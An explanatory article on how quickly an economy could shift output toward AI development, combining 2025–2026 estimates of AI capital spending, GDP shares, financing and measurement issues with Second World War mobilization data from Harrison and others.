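# How fast can an economy redirect its output toward advancing AI?

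## What does it mean to redirect an economy toward AI?

Redirecting an economy toward artificial intelligence (AI) means moving workers, factories, materials and electricity from their present uses to developing AI systems. Countries do something similar in major wars, when car plants switch to making tanks and house-building is postponed. Economists call this mobilization. No country has mobilized for AI, though AI already takes a noticeable share of output. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, put the world's capital expenditure on AI (spending on long-lived assets such as chips and buildings) at close to $1 trillion a year, equal to about 3 percent of US output.

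### What AI development consumes

The main ingredient is computing capacity, or compute, which comes from specialised chips that do the arithmetic of training and running AI models. Many thousands of these chips run together in data centres, large buildings that provide the necessary power, wiring and cooling. Because chips differ in performance, Epoch AI counts them as multiples of the H100, a chip that Nvidia launched in 2022. Data centres need a lot of electricity. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had about 0.2 gigawatts available at the end of 2023 and 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). The 2025 figure would supply roughly 1.5 million average American homes.

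Researchers matter too, but compute costs more. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, spent about $9.7 billion in 2025, 70 percent of it on compute. Research and development compute cost $4.1 billion, compute to serve customers cost $2.7 billion, and staff and everything else cost $2.9 billion. Spending has grown quickly since then. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

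Most research compute goes to experiments. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares three companies' spending on research compute with the cost of their final training runs, the long computations that produced their released models. At OpenAI in 2024, the final runs cost about $500 million out of $5 billion. At two smaller Chinese developers, Z.ai and MiniMax, they accounted for roughly 12 and 23 percent of the spending. The rest went to trial runs, generating artificial training data, and models that were never released. A government that budgeted only for the final run of its intended model would need four to ten times that budget.

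Advancing AI is also narrower than spending on AI. In 2025, OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and serving users. A country that prioritized AI progress could in principle shift the compute that serves users to research, but it would lose the revenue that helps pay for all the compute.

### Shares of output

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of everything an economy produces in a year. The Bureau of Economic Analysis, in *Gross domestic product (GDP)*, takes the value of all the goods and services that American businesses and government produce and subtracts the value of those they use up in production, so that nothing is counted twice. Steel that goes into a car counts once, as part of the car. The share of output that goes to a purpose is the spending on that purpose divided by GDP.

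The fraction of an economy redirected toward AI depends on how imports are counted. *Resource mobilization for World War II* (Harrison, 1988) estimates that Britain, which relied heavily on American supplies, devoted 57 percent of its national income to military spending in 1943 when all the resources it used are counted, and 47 percent when net imports are subtracted. A country that buys its AI chips abroad will likewise use more resources for AI than it gives up from its own production.

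"How much could a country redirect?" can refer to a ceiling, a ramp rate or a physical result. The ceiling is the highest share of output that has gone to one purpose, or that could go to it and be sustained. Sustaining a high share is harder than reaching it. Harrison estimates in *The economics of World War II* that Germany and Japan were each devoting about three-quarters of output to the war in 1944, just before their economies collapsed. The ramp rate is how fast the share or the physical output rises, measured in percentage points of GDP per year or as a yearly multiple. The physical result is the extra machines that the money buys.

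A hypothetical country shows how much these can differ. It has a GDP of $10 trillion and spends $100 billion a year on AI machines, at $1 million each. In year 1, its government doubles that budget and cuts other spending by the same amount. Manufacturers cannot expand production that fast, so half of the extra money goes to higher prices. The country orders 150,000 machines instead of the 200,000 it could have bought at the old price. Each order takes a year to arrive.

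| | Year 0 | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending | $100 billion | $200 billion | $200 billion |
| Share of GDP | 1% | 2% | 2% |
| Price per machine | $1.00 million | $1.33 million | $1.33 million |
| Machines ordered | 100,000 | 150,000 | 150,000 |
| Machines delivered | 100,000 | 100,000 | 150,000 |
| Machines in place at year's end | 200,000 | 300,000 | 450,000 |

The ramp rate in year 1 is one percentage point of GDP, which doubles spending from 1 to 2 percent. If voters would accept at most 4 percent, the country is already halfway to its ceiling. Yet at the end of year 1 it has exactly as many machines as it would have had without the new policy. At the end of year 2, after two years of doubled spending, it has 450,000 machines instead of 400,000, or 12.5 percent more computing.

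Real governments have run into this. Harrison's 1988 article reports that by the middle of 1942 the United States had issued war contracts worth more than its entire 1941 output, so the goods could not all be produced that year.

### Current and constant prices

Because prices change, economists calculate shares of output in two ways. A share at current prices divides a year's spending by that year's GDP, both at the prices people paid. A share at constant prices values every year's goods at the prices of a single base year. In the invented country, the share in year 1 is 2 percent at current prices and about 1.5 percent at year 0 prices.

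Both numbers are correct. In *World War II*, Harrison (2019) explains alongside his table of military spending that current prices measure willingness to sacrifice other uses of resources, while constant prices measure changes in relative volumes. Current prices are therefore the better guide to what a population will bear, and constant prices to the number of tanks or chips produced.

The military share of output can be higher or lower at current prices than at constant prices. In the wartime Soviet Union, weapons became cheaper and food more expensive, so the military share was far lower at current prices than at prewar prices. The base year also matters. American war outlays in 1944 were about 42 percent of output at current prices, 40 percent at 1939 prices and 45 percent at 1958 prices.

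Epoch AI estimates that chips have historically become about 30 percent more cost-effective each year, so a constant budget buys more compute over time. But the hourly price of renting a chip rose by about 30 percent in the early months of 2026, as AI developers competed for scarce capacity. A sudden national push to advance AI would add to that scarcity.

### Stocks, flows and lead times

Spending is a flow, measured in dollars per year, while compute is a stock, the total of all working chips bought so far. Higher spending raises the stock only as new purchases accumulate, and part of any spending just replaces chips that have worn out. The official US measure of gross private domestic investment therefore counts both replacements and additions.

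A capital stock responds faster to a change in spending when a year's purchases are large relative to what already exists. AI compute is unusual because so much of it is new. The world's stock tripled in 2025, so about two-thirds of it was less than a year old at the end of the year. If sales had then stayed flat, the stock would still have grown by about two-thirds in 2026 and two-fifths in 2027. An electricity grid responds slowly because its plants and lines were built over decades and each year's additions are small by comparison. Even a large jump in spending takes a long time to change the grid's size noticeably.

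Lead time, the delay between ordering something and having it in use, slows the response further. Epoch AI estimates that chipmakers had sold the equivalent of 20 million H100s by the end of 2025. About 16 million of those were running if installation takes three months, and 12 million if it takes six. These delays are short because the chips already exist and the data centres are ready to house them. Building factories and power stations takes far longer.

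Inputs with different lead times also have to arrive together. In March 1942, American army officers warned the munitions coordinating board that the country would end up with "guns without gun sights, tanks without guns, planes without bomb sights". The equivalent for AI would be chips without electricity. The input whose supply grows slowest is the bottleneck and sets the pace for the rest.

### Reassigning, converting, building

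The quickest way to redirect resources toward AI development is to reassign existing compute, because no new chips have to be made. Plenty of compute could be reassigned. Epoch AI estimates that the five best-equipped developers together used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and the rest served smaller developers, recommendation systems for social media and advertising, and many other uses. Reassignment can happen through an ordinary commercial deal, as when Anthropic agreed in 2026 to rent an entire data centre, with chips equivalent to about 300,000 H100s, from its competitor xAI. A government could also reassign compute by buying it or by issuing an order.

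Reassignment has a limit, though. In an illustration from Epoch AI, two companies hold 20 percent of the world's compute and their share grows by about a third each year. They have 40 percent after two and a half years and about 80 percent after five. After that, chip production limits how fast their compute can grow.

Conversion means turning existing factories to a new product. To prepare for it, Soviet planners spread defence orders through civilian industry before the war, so many ordinary plants could switch to weapons as soon as fighting began. The nearest equivalent for AI is a chip plant that moves production lines from phone or car chips to AI chips. How much output this yields depends on how similar the old and new products are.

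Building new factories can expand output the most, but it takes the longest. The American government did this on an enormous scale during World War II. *The Economics of America's World War II Mobilization* quotes an estimate that the government's direct investment raised the economy's productive capacity by as much as half.

A country in a hurry would use all of these at once, and its growth in the first year could be a poor guide to its growth in the third. Reassigning existing compute inflates the ramp rate early on, but once there is none left to reassign, growth has to come from the factories.

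### AI takeoff and the speed of redirection

AI takeoff is the period in which AI goes from having large economic effects to doing nearly all the work that people do. In a 2023 forecasting model from Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, takeoff begins when AI could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and ends at 100 percent. "Readily" means that automating the tasks would be profitable and that organisations could do it within a year if they prioritised it. Cognitive tasks include the thinking in manual jobs, such as a plumber deciding how to approach a repair.

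That definition of takeoff is based on what AI is able to do. The longer Open Philanthropy *Takeoff speeds report* distinguishes this from takeoff in AI's actual impact, which could lag by decades if regulation or scarce equipment kept capable systems out of use.

Spending enters the model through a multiplication:

effective compute = software × operations per dollar × dollars spent

Effective compute is the compute used in the largest training run, with better algorithms counted as extra chips. It is the product of spending, compute per dollar and algorithmic efficiency, so their growth rates add, and faster growth in spending directly shortens takeoff. Open Philanthropy's best guess was that going from AI that can do 20 percent of tasks to AI that can do all of them would take about 10,000 times more effective compute, though it considered anything from 10 times to 100 million times plausible.

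In the model, effective compute grows about fivefold a year while developers can keep devoting a larger fraction of the world's chips to a single training run, and about 2.5-fold a year once that fraction reaches its limit. A 10,000-fold increase takes a little under six years at the faster rate and ten years at the slower one. Neither figure includes the help that AI itself would give to research and production. When the model includes that help and accounts for uncertainty in all the inputs, the median takeoff takes about three years.

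The 2023 model also assumed that the world's spending on AI chips could double every three years or so once investors and governments saw what was at stake. This guess was based on chip-industry revenues, the time it takes to build a chip plant and the growth of munitions output in wartime. It looks low so far, because the largest cloud companies have been raising their capital expenditure by about 70 percent a year, which doubles it in sixteen months.

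War production is relevant to forecasting AI because the war economies made the largest and fastest diversions of output on record. By Harrison's figures, the Soviet Union shifted 44 percent of its output from civilian to military use in two years, and the United States shifted more than 30 percent. Even the most famous single government projects were far smaller. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan project get* puts the atomic bomb programme at 0.4 percent of American GDP at its peak and the Apollo moon programme at 0.8 percent. The comparison with war may mislead, because Britain, Germany and the United States all began with idle workers and factories, so part of their war output added to civilian production instead of replacing it. People also accepted sacrifices in wartime that they would otherwise have refused, and ordinary engineering works could make much of what the war required,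 but they cannot make advanced chips.

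## How much output goes to AI now, and who pays for it?

Published estimates of AI's share of American output in 2026 run from under 1 percent to about 3 percent, mainly because they count different things. Some cover investment inside the United States, while others cover American companies' spending worldwide. Only some try to separate AI from ordinary computing.

### The share in 2026

Isabel Juniewicz of Epoch AI calculated that investment within the United States in data centres, computing hardware and networking took 1.4 percent of GDP in the first quarter of 2026, up from 0.7 percent before the boom, so the boom has added about 0.7 percentage points. To separate AI from ordinary computing, Epoch AI extended the 2015–2022 trend in spending on computers and attributed everything above that line to AI. This would overstate AI spending if some of the extra money went to office computers,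 and understate it if companies cut their ordinary computer budgets to pay for AI. Both may have happened.

Shares calculated from company accounts are larger. Fitzgerald (2026) found in *Follow the CAPEX* that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together spent more than $210 billion on capital expenditure in the third quarter of 2026, 84 percent more than a year earlier. The four companies expect to spend $720–740 billion over the whole year, about 2.3 percent of a US GDP of roughly $32 trillion. The Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, estimates the biggest American technology companies' spending on computing clusters at about $670 billion, or 2 percent of GDP.

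Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026) warn against reading such totals as AI spending in their Federal Reserve note, *The AI Buildout and the Economy*. Company totals include investment unrelated to AI, such as Amazon's warehouses, and leave out many data centres that the companies lease. They also include spending outside the United States. Epoch AI's customs data suggest that 72 percent of the AI compute sold since 2022 ended up in the United States. Applying that fraction to the four companies' plans gives about $525 billion, or 1.6 percent of GDP. That is close to Juniewicz's 1.4 percent, which covers the start of a year in which spending kept rising. Geography therefore seems to explain most of the gap between the companies' total and Juniewicz's estimate.

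A third approach counts the value of the AI computing used each year, instead of spending on new machines. The economics blog Conversable Economist (2026) reports Anton Korinek and Patrick McKelvey's estimate of about $250 billion a year. This is less than spending on new machines because a company that buys a chip pays upfront for several years of use.

| What the estimate counts | Amount per year | Share of US GDP |
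|---|---|---|
| AI computing used (Korinek and McKelvey) | $250 billion | 0.8% |
| Computing infrastructure built in the US, early 2026 (Epoch AI) | about $450 billion | 1.4% |
| Big US technology companies' computing clusters (Carnegie Endowment) | $670 billion | 2% |
| All capex of four US companies (Fitzgerald) | $720–740 billion | 2.3% |

The widest count, from the market research firm TrendForce, covers five American and four Chinese companies. TrendForce expects them to make $957 billion in capital expenditures in 2026, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*. That is about 0.8 percent of world output, which is roughly $120 trillion a year. If the companies spend the $1.5 trillion that TrendForce forecasts for 2027, the share will rise to about 1.2 percent. The 2026 total equals 3 percent of US GDP, but that is a poor comparison because the total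 includes Chinese companies such as ByteDance and Alibaba.

### How fast the share is rising

Five American companies (Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Alphabet) spent about $97 billion on capital projects in 2020 and more than $400 billion in 2025. *Financing the AI Buildout*, a Brookings Institution paper (Van Nieuwerburgh 2026), projects that they will spend more than $800 billion in 2026. Their spending rose from about 0.5 percent of US GDP in 2020 to 1.3 percent in 2025, an average increase of less than 0.2 percentage points a year. It is projected to reach 2.5 percent in 2026, an increase of about 1.2 points in one year. Roughly seven-tenths of the equipment goes to American sites, so the increase inside the United States in 2026 is probably nearer 0.9 points.

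Professional forecasters underestimated AI spending. Wall Street's consensus for AI capex in 2026 rose from about $485 billion in January to about $730 billion in July, The Next Web (2026) reports. TrendForce has also raised its growth forecast for 2027 from 50 to 60 percent.

### What imports do to the figures

As wartime Britain did, the United States spends a larger share of GDP than it diverts from its own production, because foreign factories make most of the computing hardware. American investment in computing equipment is about $400 billion a year, nearly triple its 2023 level, and net imports of it have risen almost as much. Because GDP includes the investment and subtracts the imports, the equipment boom has added roughly nothing to American output in the official statistics.

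Claims about AI's contribution to growth often ignore imports. In Van Nieuwerburgh's March 2026 draft, AI investment accounts for essentially all US GDP growth in the last quarter of 2025, but that figure appears to leave imports out. Soto and colleagues subtract imports and find that the contribution varies a great deal from quarter to quarter. When imports rose sharply, they offset much of the investment.

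But the official subtraction goes too far, according to Epoch AI's *The Nvidia-sized hole in US GDP statistics* (2026). Nvidia designs its chips in the United States, pays contractors such as the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC to make them, and sells them abroad to companies that build servers and sell those to American data centre owners. In Epoch AI's invented example, Nvidia pays $10,000 to have a chip made and sells it for $40,000 to a server maker, which charges the American buyer $50,000.

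In that example, American designers created $30,000 of the value and foreign companies created $20,000. The accounts should therefore show $50,000 of investment, $50,000 of imports and $30,000 of exports. Official statisticians record the investment and the imports but miss the exports, because no goods leave the country and TSMC does not pay for Nvidia's designs. As a result, the chip adds nothing to measured American GDP.

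The Bureau of Economic Analysis confirmed this account of its methods to Epoch AI. Under international guidelines, countries should record such sales as exports, but the bureau has said the data are hard to collect. Critics also objected that the change would count goods made overseas as American exports and undercut efforts to bring factories home. Taiwan follows the guidelines and therefore leaves Nvidia's income out of its GDP, so no country's GDP includes that income.

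Epoch AI estimates that the omission lowered measured US growth by about 0.3 percentage points over the past year, when the latest quarterly growth rate was 1.5 percent. If Nvidia's profits kept growing at their recent pace, the gap would approach two percentage points by the end of 2028. The problem seems confined to chips. An AI agent that Epoch AI used to review 414 American industries attributed about $140 billion of missing output to semiconductors and about $4 billion to everything else.

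Adding the missing $140 billion to a GDP of $32 trillion barely changes AI's share of spending. It has a larger effect on the estimate of how much American output goes into AI, because it counts much of a chip's price as American rather than foreign value. However, Epoch AI measures the missing value by Nvidia's operating income, which is what remains after the company has paid its engineers and suppliers. That profit transfers money from chip buyers to Nvidia's shareholders without taking workers or steel from other uses. The United States has therefore redirected fewer real resources toward AI than the spending shares suggest.

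### A projection to 2032

Van Nieuwerburgh, a finance professor at Columbia Business School, estimates that the American AI buildout will cost $10.3 trillion from 2025 to 2032, an average of 3.63 percent of GDP a year. His calculation starts with a 200-megawatt AI campus. The building costs about $2.2 billion, the power infrastructure $0.4 billion, and the chips and other computing equipment $5.6 billion. The total is $8.2 billion, or $41 billion per gigawatt.

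He then estimates, according to EconoTimes' *AI Infrastructure Scenario Would Top Past U.S. Investment Booms by GDP Share*, that 183 gigawatts of new capacity will open by the end of 2032, another 117 will open later, and 227 will never open. The country now has about 57 gigawatts of data centres. At $41 billion per gigawatt, the 183 gigawatts account for $7.5 trillion. Most of the remaining $2.8 trillion would presumably go to campuses still under construction at the end of 2032.

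Spending started low, so averaging 3.63 percent over eight years requires a much higher share later. If the share averages 2 percent in 2025 and 2026, which is generous by Epoch AI's count, it has to average about 4.2 percent over the following six years.

The completion rate is the projection's most fragile assumption. The projection already excludes 43 percent of the 527 gigawatts in the pipeline, but nobody knows the right fraction. If another tenth of the pipeline failed to open by 2032 and companies never spent the money, the total would fall by about $2.2 trillion and the average share by about 0.8 percentage points. Van Nieuwerburgh warns that shortages of chips and memory, slow grid connections and local opposition could keep much of the capacity from coming online.

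The estimate is proportional to the cost per gigawatt, so a 10 percent error in that cost shifts the average share of GDP by about 0.4 points. Replacing chips that wear out or become outdated could raise the total. The March draft multiplied new capacity by its cost and left out replacement, although a chip installed in 2026 may well need replacing before 2032. It estimated $8.2 trillion, or 2.8 percent of GDP, and the estimate grew by a quarter in six months. The estimate is best read as the cost of one plausible path, and it does not show that the economy can follow that path.

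### Earlier peacetime booms

The projected share would exceed those of the major American infrastructure booms. Van Nieuwerburgh also ranks it above the nineteenth-century canal boom. The railroad and telecom figures below are from his September paper, and the highway and electrification figures are from the March draft.

| Boom | Years | Average share of US GDP |
|---|---|---|
| AI (projected) | 2025–2032 | 3.63% |
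| Railroads | 1870–1890 | 2.24% |
| Interstate highways | 1956–1973 | 1.6% |
| Electrification | 1905–1925 | 1.1% |
| Telecom and fibre | 1996–2003 | 1.10% |

The decimal places make the ranking look more certain than it is. Van Nieuwerburgh told Brookings in October that he had assembled the historical figures on different bases and that the railroad estimate may be too low because it leaves out locomotives and rolling stock. The AI figure includes chips, which are roughly the equivalent of the trains and make up most of the cost. Without the computing equipment, the AI share would be about 1.2 percent, roughly half the railroad figure. Adding the trains to the railroad total would be a better way to make the two comparable, and would also narrow the gap.

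The comparison also makes the AI boom look relatively larger because the railroad figure averages over twenty years that include a deep slump, while the AI figure covers eight years of projected expansion. *The AI spending boom terrifies me* (Ahamed, 2026), by a historian who has written a book on the railroad boom of the 1870s, puts investment in that boom at 2 to 3 percent of GDP.

With those caveats, the record suggests that private investors have put 2 to 3 percent of American output into a single new technology without the government using wartime powers. AI spending is already in or near that range when measured by company accounts, and about halfway there when measured by investment within the United States.

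### From cash flow to borrowed money

Until recently the largest technology companies paid for new data centres mostly from operating cash flow, the cash a business generates before it invests anything. Using the five companies' filings, Epoch AI found that capex had grown about 70 percent a year since the spring of 2023, while operating cash flow had grown about 23 percent a year. On those trends, capex would overtake operating cash flow around the third quarter of 2026.

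Capital spending at the big technology companies overtook their operating cash flow on schedule or slightly early, in the second quarter according to Advisor Perspectives (2026). For the third quarter, the Chinese business report *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负* (王, 2026) lists negative free cash flow of $33.5 billion at Amazon, $9.1 billion at Alphabet and $2.1 billion at Meta, and positive free cash flow of $18.6 billion at Microsoft. Epoch AI's trend lines had free cash flow turning negative in early 2027 at Alphabet and in the second half of that year at Meta. One-off costs explain part of the difference between those projections and the results, since Alphabet paid a $5.2 billion European fine and built up a stock of its own chips for sale.

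None of these companies is losing money. Accountants spread the cost of a data centre over its useful life, so a company can report large profits while its cash runs down. If the five companies' capex and operating cash flow were both $800 billion in 2026 and then followed Epoch AI's trends, they would need about $380 billion of outside money in 2027 and $1.1 trillion, or about 3 percent of GDP, in 2028. The rating agency S&P expects the largest builders to have negative free cash flow in both 2026 and 2027, and does not expect a recovery until about 2029.

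Technology companies raise some of the money in ordinary ways. The Decoder reports that Alphabet raised $85 billion by selling shares and that Amazon sold bonds. A growing part comes through deals in which someone else owns the data centre. Morgan Stanley expects outside investors to supply more than half of the $2.9 trillion that the big technology companies need for computing from 2025 to 2028. Private credit funds, which lend pension and insurance money directly to borrowers, would provide about $800 billion of it.

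Meta's Hyperion data centre, with a capacity of about 2 gigawatts, is an example of such a deal. The project cost about $30 billion, which is consistent with the price of the buildings and power supply without the chips. Including chips, the total would be about $82 billion at Van Nieuwerburgh's prices. Meta sold 80 percent of the project to Blue Owl, a private credit firm, for about $2.5 billion. In October 2025 their joint venture borrowed $27 billion, or 90 percent of the project's value.

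Meta will rent the site on a series of four-year leases from 2029 to 2049. It can leave at the end of any lease, but if the site then sells for less than a guaranteed minimum, Meta must pay the difference. This protects lenders for twenty years, and under American accounting rules Meta records neither the future rent nor the guarantee as debt. In return, Meta pays an interest rate at least one percentage point higher than it would have paid on its own bonds, which adds more than $5 billion over the life of the loan.

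Deals like this bring in more money, because a pension fund that would never buy Meta shares may buy debt that Meta's rent will repay. They also make the total hard to measure. The rating agency Moody's counted about $970 billion of lease commitments at the largest technology companies, of which $660 billion was not on their balance sheets. This is another reason to expect company capex to understate the boom.

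### What would stop the money

Private investors stop funding data centres when they no longer expect the next one to be profitable, which can happen while factories and power companies still have spare capacity. Van Nieuwerburgh calculates that the buildout would need $3.7 trillion of revenue a year by 2032, about 9 percent of GDP, to earn a 10 percent return. A 10 percent return on $10.3 trillion is only about $1 trillion, so most of the revenue would have to cover electricity, other running costs and the rapid depreciation of the chips.

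OpenAI and Anthropic together had revenue of around $100 billion a year when the paper came out. Slashdot's *Just How Big is the AI Buildout* (2026) quotes a Reuters report in which Van Nieuwerburgh notes that revenue would have to grow by roughly 80 percent a year from there. This comparison overstates the difficulty, because other companies also earn money from AI. Meta uses it to target advertisements, and cloud companies rent computing to thousands of businesses. In the third quarter of 2026, cloud revenue grew by 39 percent at Amazon, 48 percent at Microsoft's Azure and 103 percent at Google. Only Google is growing faster than the required rate, and it would have to sustain that pace for six years.

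Higher interest rates alone have not slowed builders, who are too eager to be deterred by recent increases, according to Van Nieuwerburgh (cited in Brown, 2026, *AI's never-before-seen capital grab*). They would slow more if lenders became less willing to lend. Builders typically borrow 70 to 80 percent of the cost of the buildings and power supply, so a modest fall in a site's value can wipe out the owners' stake. Most of the loans depend on rent from a handful of tenants, who depend on a few AI developers. If demand disappointed, several tenants could give up leases at the same time, and lenders would take losses together. New loans would then become scarce, even for sound projects.

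Van Nieuwerburgh expects this to happen sooner or later, because every property boom he knows of has ended in oversupply and falling prices. The railroad boom of the early 1870s fits that pattern, since it ended in the financial panic of 1873. Conditions in 2026 point the other way for now. Chip rents rose early in the year, and Microsoft has $677 billion in signed contracts for future business, 73 percent more than a year earlier.

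Shareholders of listed companies can restrain spending sooner than lenders can. Alphabet lost more than 12 percent of its market value in a day after its October results, its worst fall since it went public, though weak advertising revenue contributed. Yet neither Alphabet nor Amazon cut its spending plans, and Meta raised the bottom of its spending range. Of the four companies that Fitzgerald tracks, only Microsoft lowered its forecast, by $5 billion, because outside suppliers were late delivering data centre capacity.

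A government that put AI first could keep building after private lenders had stopped, because it would not need a commercial return. But it would still compete for the same savings. The federal government already borrows about $2 trillion a year, and covering the $1.1 trillion gap the five companies would face in 2028 would increase that by more than half.

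## How much of their output did the powers of the Second World War divert, and how fast?

Governments have diverted savings, labour and materials from private use before, on a far larger scale than the AI boom. Harrison compared how six great powers did this in the Second World War, and his table gives their military spending as a percentage of national income.

| | 1939 | 1940 | 1941 | 1942 | 1943 | 1944 |
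|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1 | 2 | 11 | 31 | 42 | 42 |
| Britain | 15 | 44 | 53 | 52 | 55 | 53 |
| Germany | 23 | 40 | 52 | 64 | 70 | – |
| Soviet Union (1937 prices) | – | 17 | 28 | 61 | 61 | 53 |
| Japan | 22 | 22 | 27 | 33 | 43 | 76 |
| Italy | 8 | 12 | 23 | 22 | 21 | – |

All the rows use current prices except the Soviet one, because current prices would substantially understate the Soviet effort. Harrison (1998), in *The Soviet Union*, reports that by 1943 mass production had cut weapon prices by 40 percent, while food prices in the farmers' markets had risen tenfold. At current prices, defence therefore peaked at only 30 percent of the official Soviet measure of output. The British row divides by net national expenditure, which is smaller than GDP, so British shares would be somewhat lower on the American basis.

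The share of output diverted to the war rose by 29 percentage points in Britain and 17 points in Germany in 1940. In 1942 it rose by 20 points in the United States and 33 points in the Soviet Union. Japan matched the Soviet increase in 1944, shortly before its economy collapsed. Capital spending by the five big American technology companies may rise by 1.2 points of GDP in 2026, about one-seventeenth of the American increase in 1942.

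The share of output diverted rose most in the first full year of war for every power except Japan. The pace then dropped quickly. Britain added nine percentage points in 1941 and only two more by 1943, and the United States added eleven in 1943 and none in 1944. Multiplying the best year's rise by three or four would therefore greatly overestimate how much a power diverted over three or four years.

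### The shrinking Soviet economy

The share of Soviet output going to the war rose both because the war effort used more and because total output shrank. The German army overran territory where about 62 million Soviet citizens had lived in 1938, and GDP fell by a third in two years. Multiplying Harrison's shares by his GDP estimates separates the two effects (in billions of dollars at 1990 prices).

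| Soviet Union | 1940 | 1941 | 1942 | 1943 | 1944 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP | 417 | 359 | 274 | 305 | 362 |
| Military share | 17% | 28% | 61% | 61% | 53% |
| Military resources | 71 | 101 | 167 | 186 | 192 |
| GDP less military resources | 346 | 258 | 107 | 119 | 170 |

Military resources grew about 2.4 times between 1940 and 1942. If the economy had stayed at its 1940 size, the war effort of 1942 would have taken 40 percent of it instead of 61 percent. So about 23 points of the 44-point rise in the military share came from a bigger war effort and 21 from a smaller economy. In 1942 alone, the shrinking economy accounted for a little under half of the 33-point rise.

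The US economy, by contrast, grew by 28 percent between 1941 and 1943. The military share of output rose from 11 to 43 percent at constant prices, but nonmilitary output fell by only about 18 percent. In the Soviet Union, nonmilitary output fell by 69 percent between 1940 and 1942, before counting Allied aid. That percentage loss was nearly four times the American one, although the Soviet Union shifted 44 percentage points of its output to the military, compared with 32 in the United States.

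### Counting Lend-Lease once

National figures also count some weapons twice. From March 1941 the United States supplied its allies under Lend-Lease, which did not require them to pay in dollars. When it sent a tank to Britain, the American government recorded the tank as spending on national security, and the British government recorded it in its own war budget.

Harrison's 1988 article removed the double counting by calculating for every country the two shares that he gives for Britain. The first counts the resources a country used for the war, wherever they came from, and measures how high a priority the war had. The second counts the resources it financed at home, whoever used them, and measures how far it mobilized its own economy. The gap between the two is net imports for Britain, worth 10 percent of national income in 1943, and net exports for the United States, worth 6 percent.

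Harrison also measured military spending against net rather than gross national product. Net national product excludes output that only replaces worn-out buildings and machines, and Harrison's version also excludes indirect taxes such as sales taxes. In wartime America those two items came to more than a fifth of gross output, so military spending in 1943 was 42 percent of gross output but 53 percent of net output.

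| 1943 | Share in the first table | Resources used, % of net product | Financed at home, % of net product |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 42 | 47 | 53 |
| Britain | 55 | 57 | 47 |
| Soviet Union | 61 | 76 | 58 |
| Germany | 70 | 76 | 60 |

Whether Britain or the United States diverted more depends on the measure. The share of national income used for the war was ten points higher in Britain, but the share of domestic production that financed the war was six points higher in the United States. Historians had long believed that Britain was far more fully mobilized. An influential 1968 comparison by the historian Berenice Carroll put Britain at 64 percent of national income in 1942 and the United States at 42 percent at most. Her method exaggerated the gap, because she divided British spending by a net total and American spending by a gross one, and counted repayments of prewar defence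 loans as British war spending.

The correction's weakness is that it treats every dollar of net imports as if it had relieved the military budget, although much of what Britain imported was food for civilians. Harrison defends this as a lower bound on what Britain mobilized at home. The gross shares are better for comparisons with AI, because estimates of AI spending divide by GDP. The net shares matter more for how long a country can sustain the effort. A country can put off replacing worn-out machines for a year or two, but its capacity shrinks if it keeps doing so.

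### Weapons came later than the money

Raymond Goldsmith, who had run economics and planning at the American War Production Board, estimated in 1946 the value of the weapons each country made. He used 1944 American prices for all of them, so that a Soviet tank and an American one count the same. Harrison reproduces his figures, in billions of dollars a year. The multiples in brackets compare each year with the one before.

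| | 1940 | 1941 | 1942 | 1943 | 1944 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1.5 | 4.5 (×3.0) | 20 (×4.4) | 38 (×1.9) | 42 (×1.1) |
| Britain | 3.5 | 6.5 (×1.9) | 9 (×1.4) | 11 (×1.2) | 11 (×1.0) |
| Soviet Union | 5 | 8.5 (×1.7) | 11.5 (×1.4) | 14 (×1.2) | 16 (×1.1) |
| Germany | 6 | 6 (×1.0) | 8.5 (×1.4) | 13.5 (×1.6) | 17 (×1.3) |

American munitions output grew 28-fold in four years, while the other three countries' output roughly tripled. The American increase was so large partly because the country started from very little. In 1940 it made less than half as many weapons as Britain, whose economy was a third the size of America's.

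Munitions output lagged behind military spending's share of the economy. Britain's military share reached four-fifths of its peak in 1940, but its munitions output did not reach four-fifths of its peak until 1942. In the United States in 1942, the military share was about three-quarters of its peak, while munitions output was less than half of its peak. Governments could recruit soldiers, place orders and start building factories within months, but the factories then needed time to produce.

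The American buildup also slowed abruptly. Munitions output more than quadrupled in 1942 and nearly doubled in 1943, but grew by only a tenth in 1944. The military share of output did not rise that year. By then the armed forces were changing what they ordered. American factories built 74,100 combat aircraft in 1944, up from 54,100 in 1943, but tank production fell by almost half.

### Idle capacity and early preparation

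The United States and Britain had room to expand output without taking much away from civilians. American unemployment was 9.5 percent in 1940 and under 2 percent from 1943. According to Harrison's 1988 article, growth in national income supplied about two-thirds of the increase in home-financed war spending in the United States, just over half in Britain and up to a third in Germany.

Economists measure this slack with the multiplier, the amount by which total output rises for each extra dollar of government spending. A multiplier above one means the spending put idle resources to work, while a multiplier below one means it displaced some private activity. The economic historian Price Fishback collected estimates in Broadberry and Harrison's *The Economics of the Second World War* (2020). Gordon and Krenn found a multiplier of about 1.8 while unemployment was still high, and 0.88 once American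 manufacturing reached capacity in late 1941. Barro's estimate for the war as a whole was 0.6. So war spending displaced little private activity at first but more within about two years, and a country that mobilizes from full employment may face that displacement from the start.

Germany used up its slack before the war. Its unemployment rate fell below 4 percent only in 1938, and between 1932 and 1938 its output grew by almost three times as much as its military spending. From 1935 to 1939 Germany made as many munitions as all its future opponents combined. It entered the war with 23 percent of output going to the military, and that share then rose more slowly than Britain's because much of the increase had already happened.

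The Soviet Union prepared even earlier and had no idle workers to draw on. Defence took about 1 percent of its output in 1928, 8 percent in 1937 and 17 percent in 1940. The number of specialised defence research, design and production facilities doubled between 1917 and 1928, again by 1935 and again by 1940. By 1939 Soviet plants were making more than a quarter of the world's military aircraft. Civilian plants with defence orders added to this capacity when the Germans invaded in June 1941.

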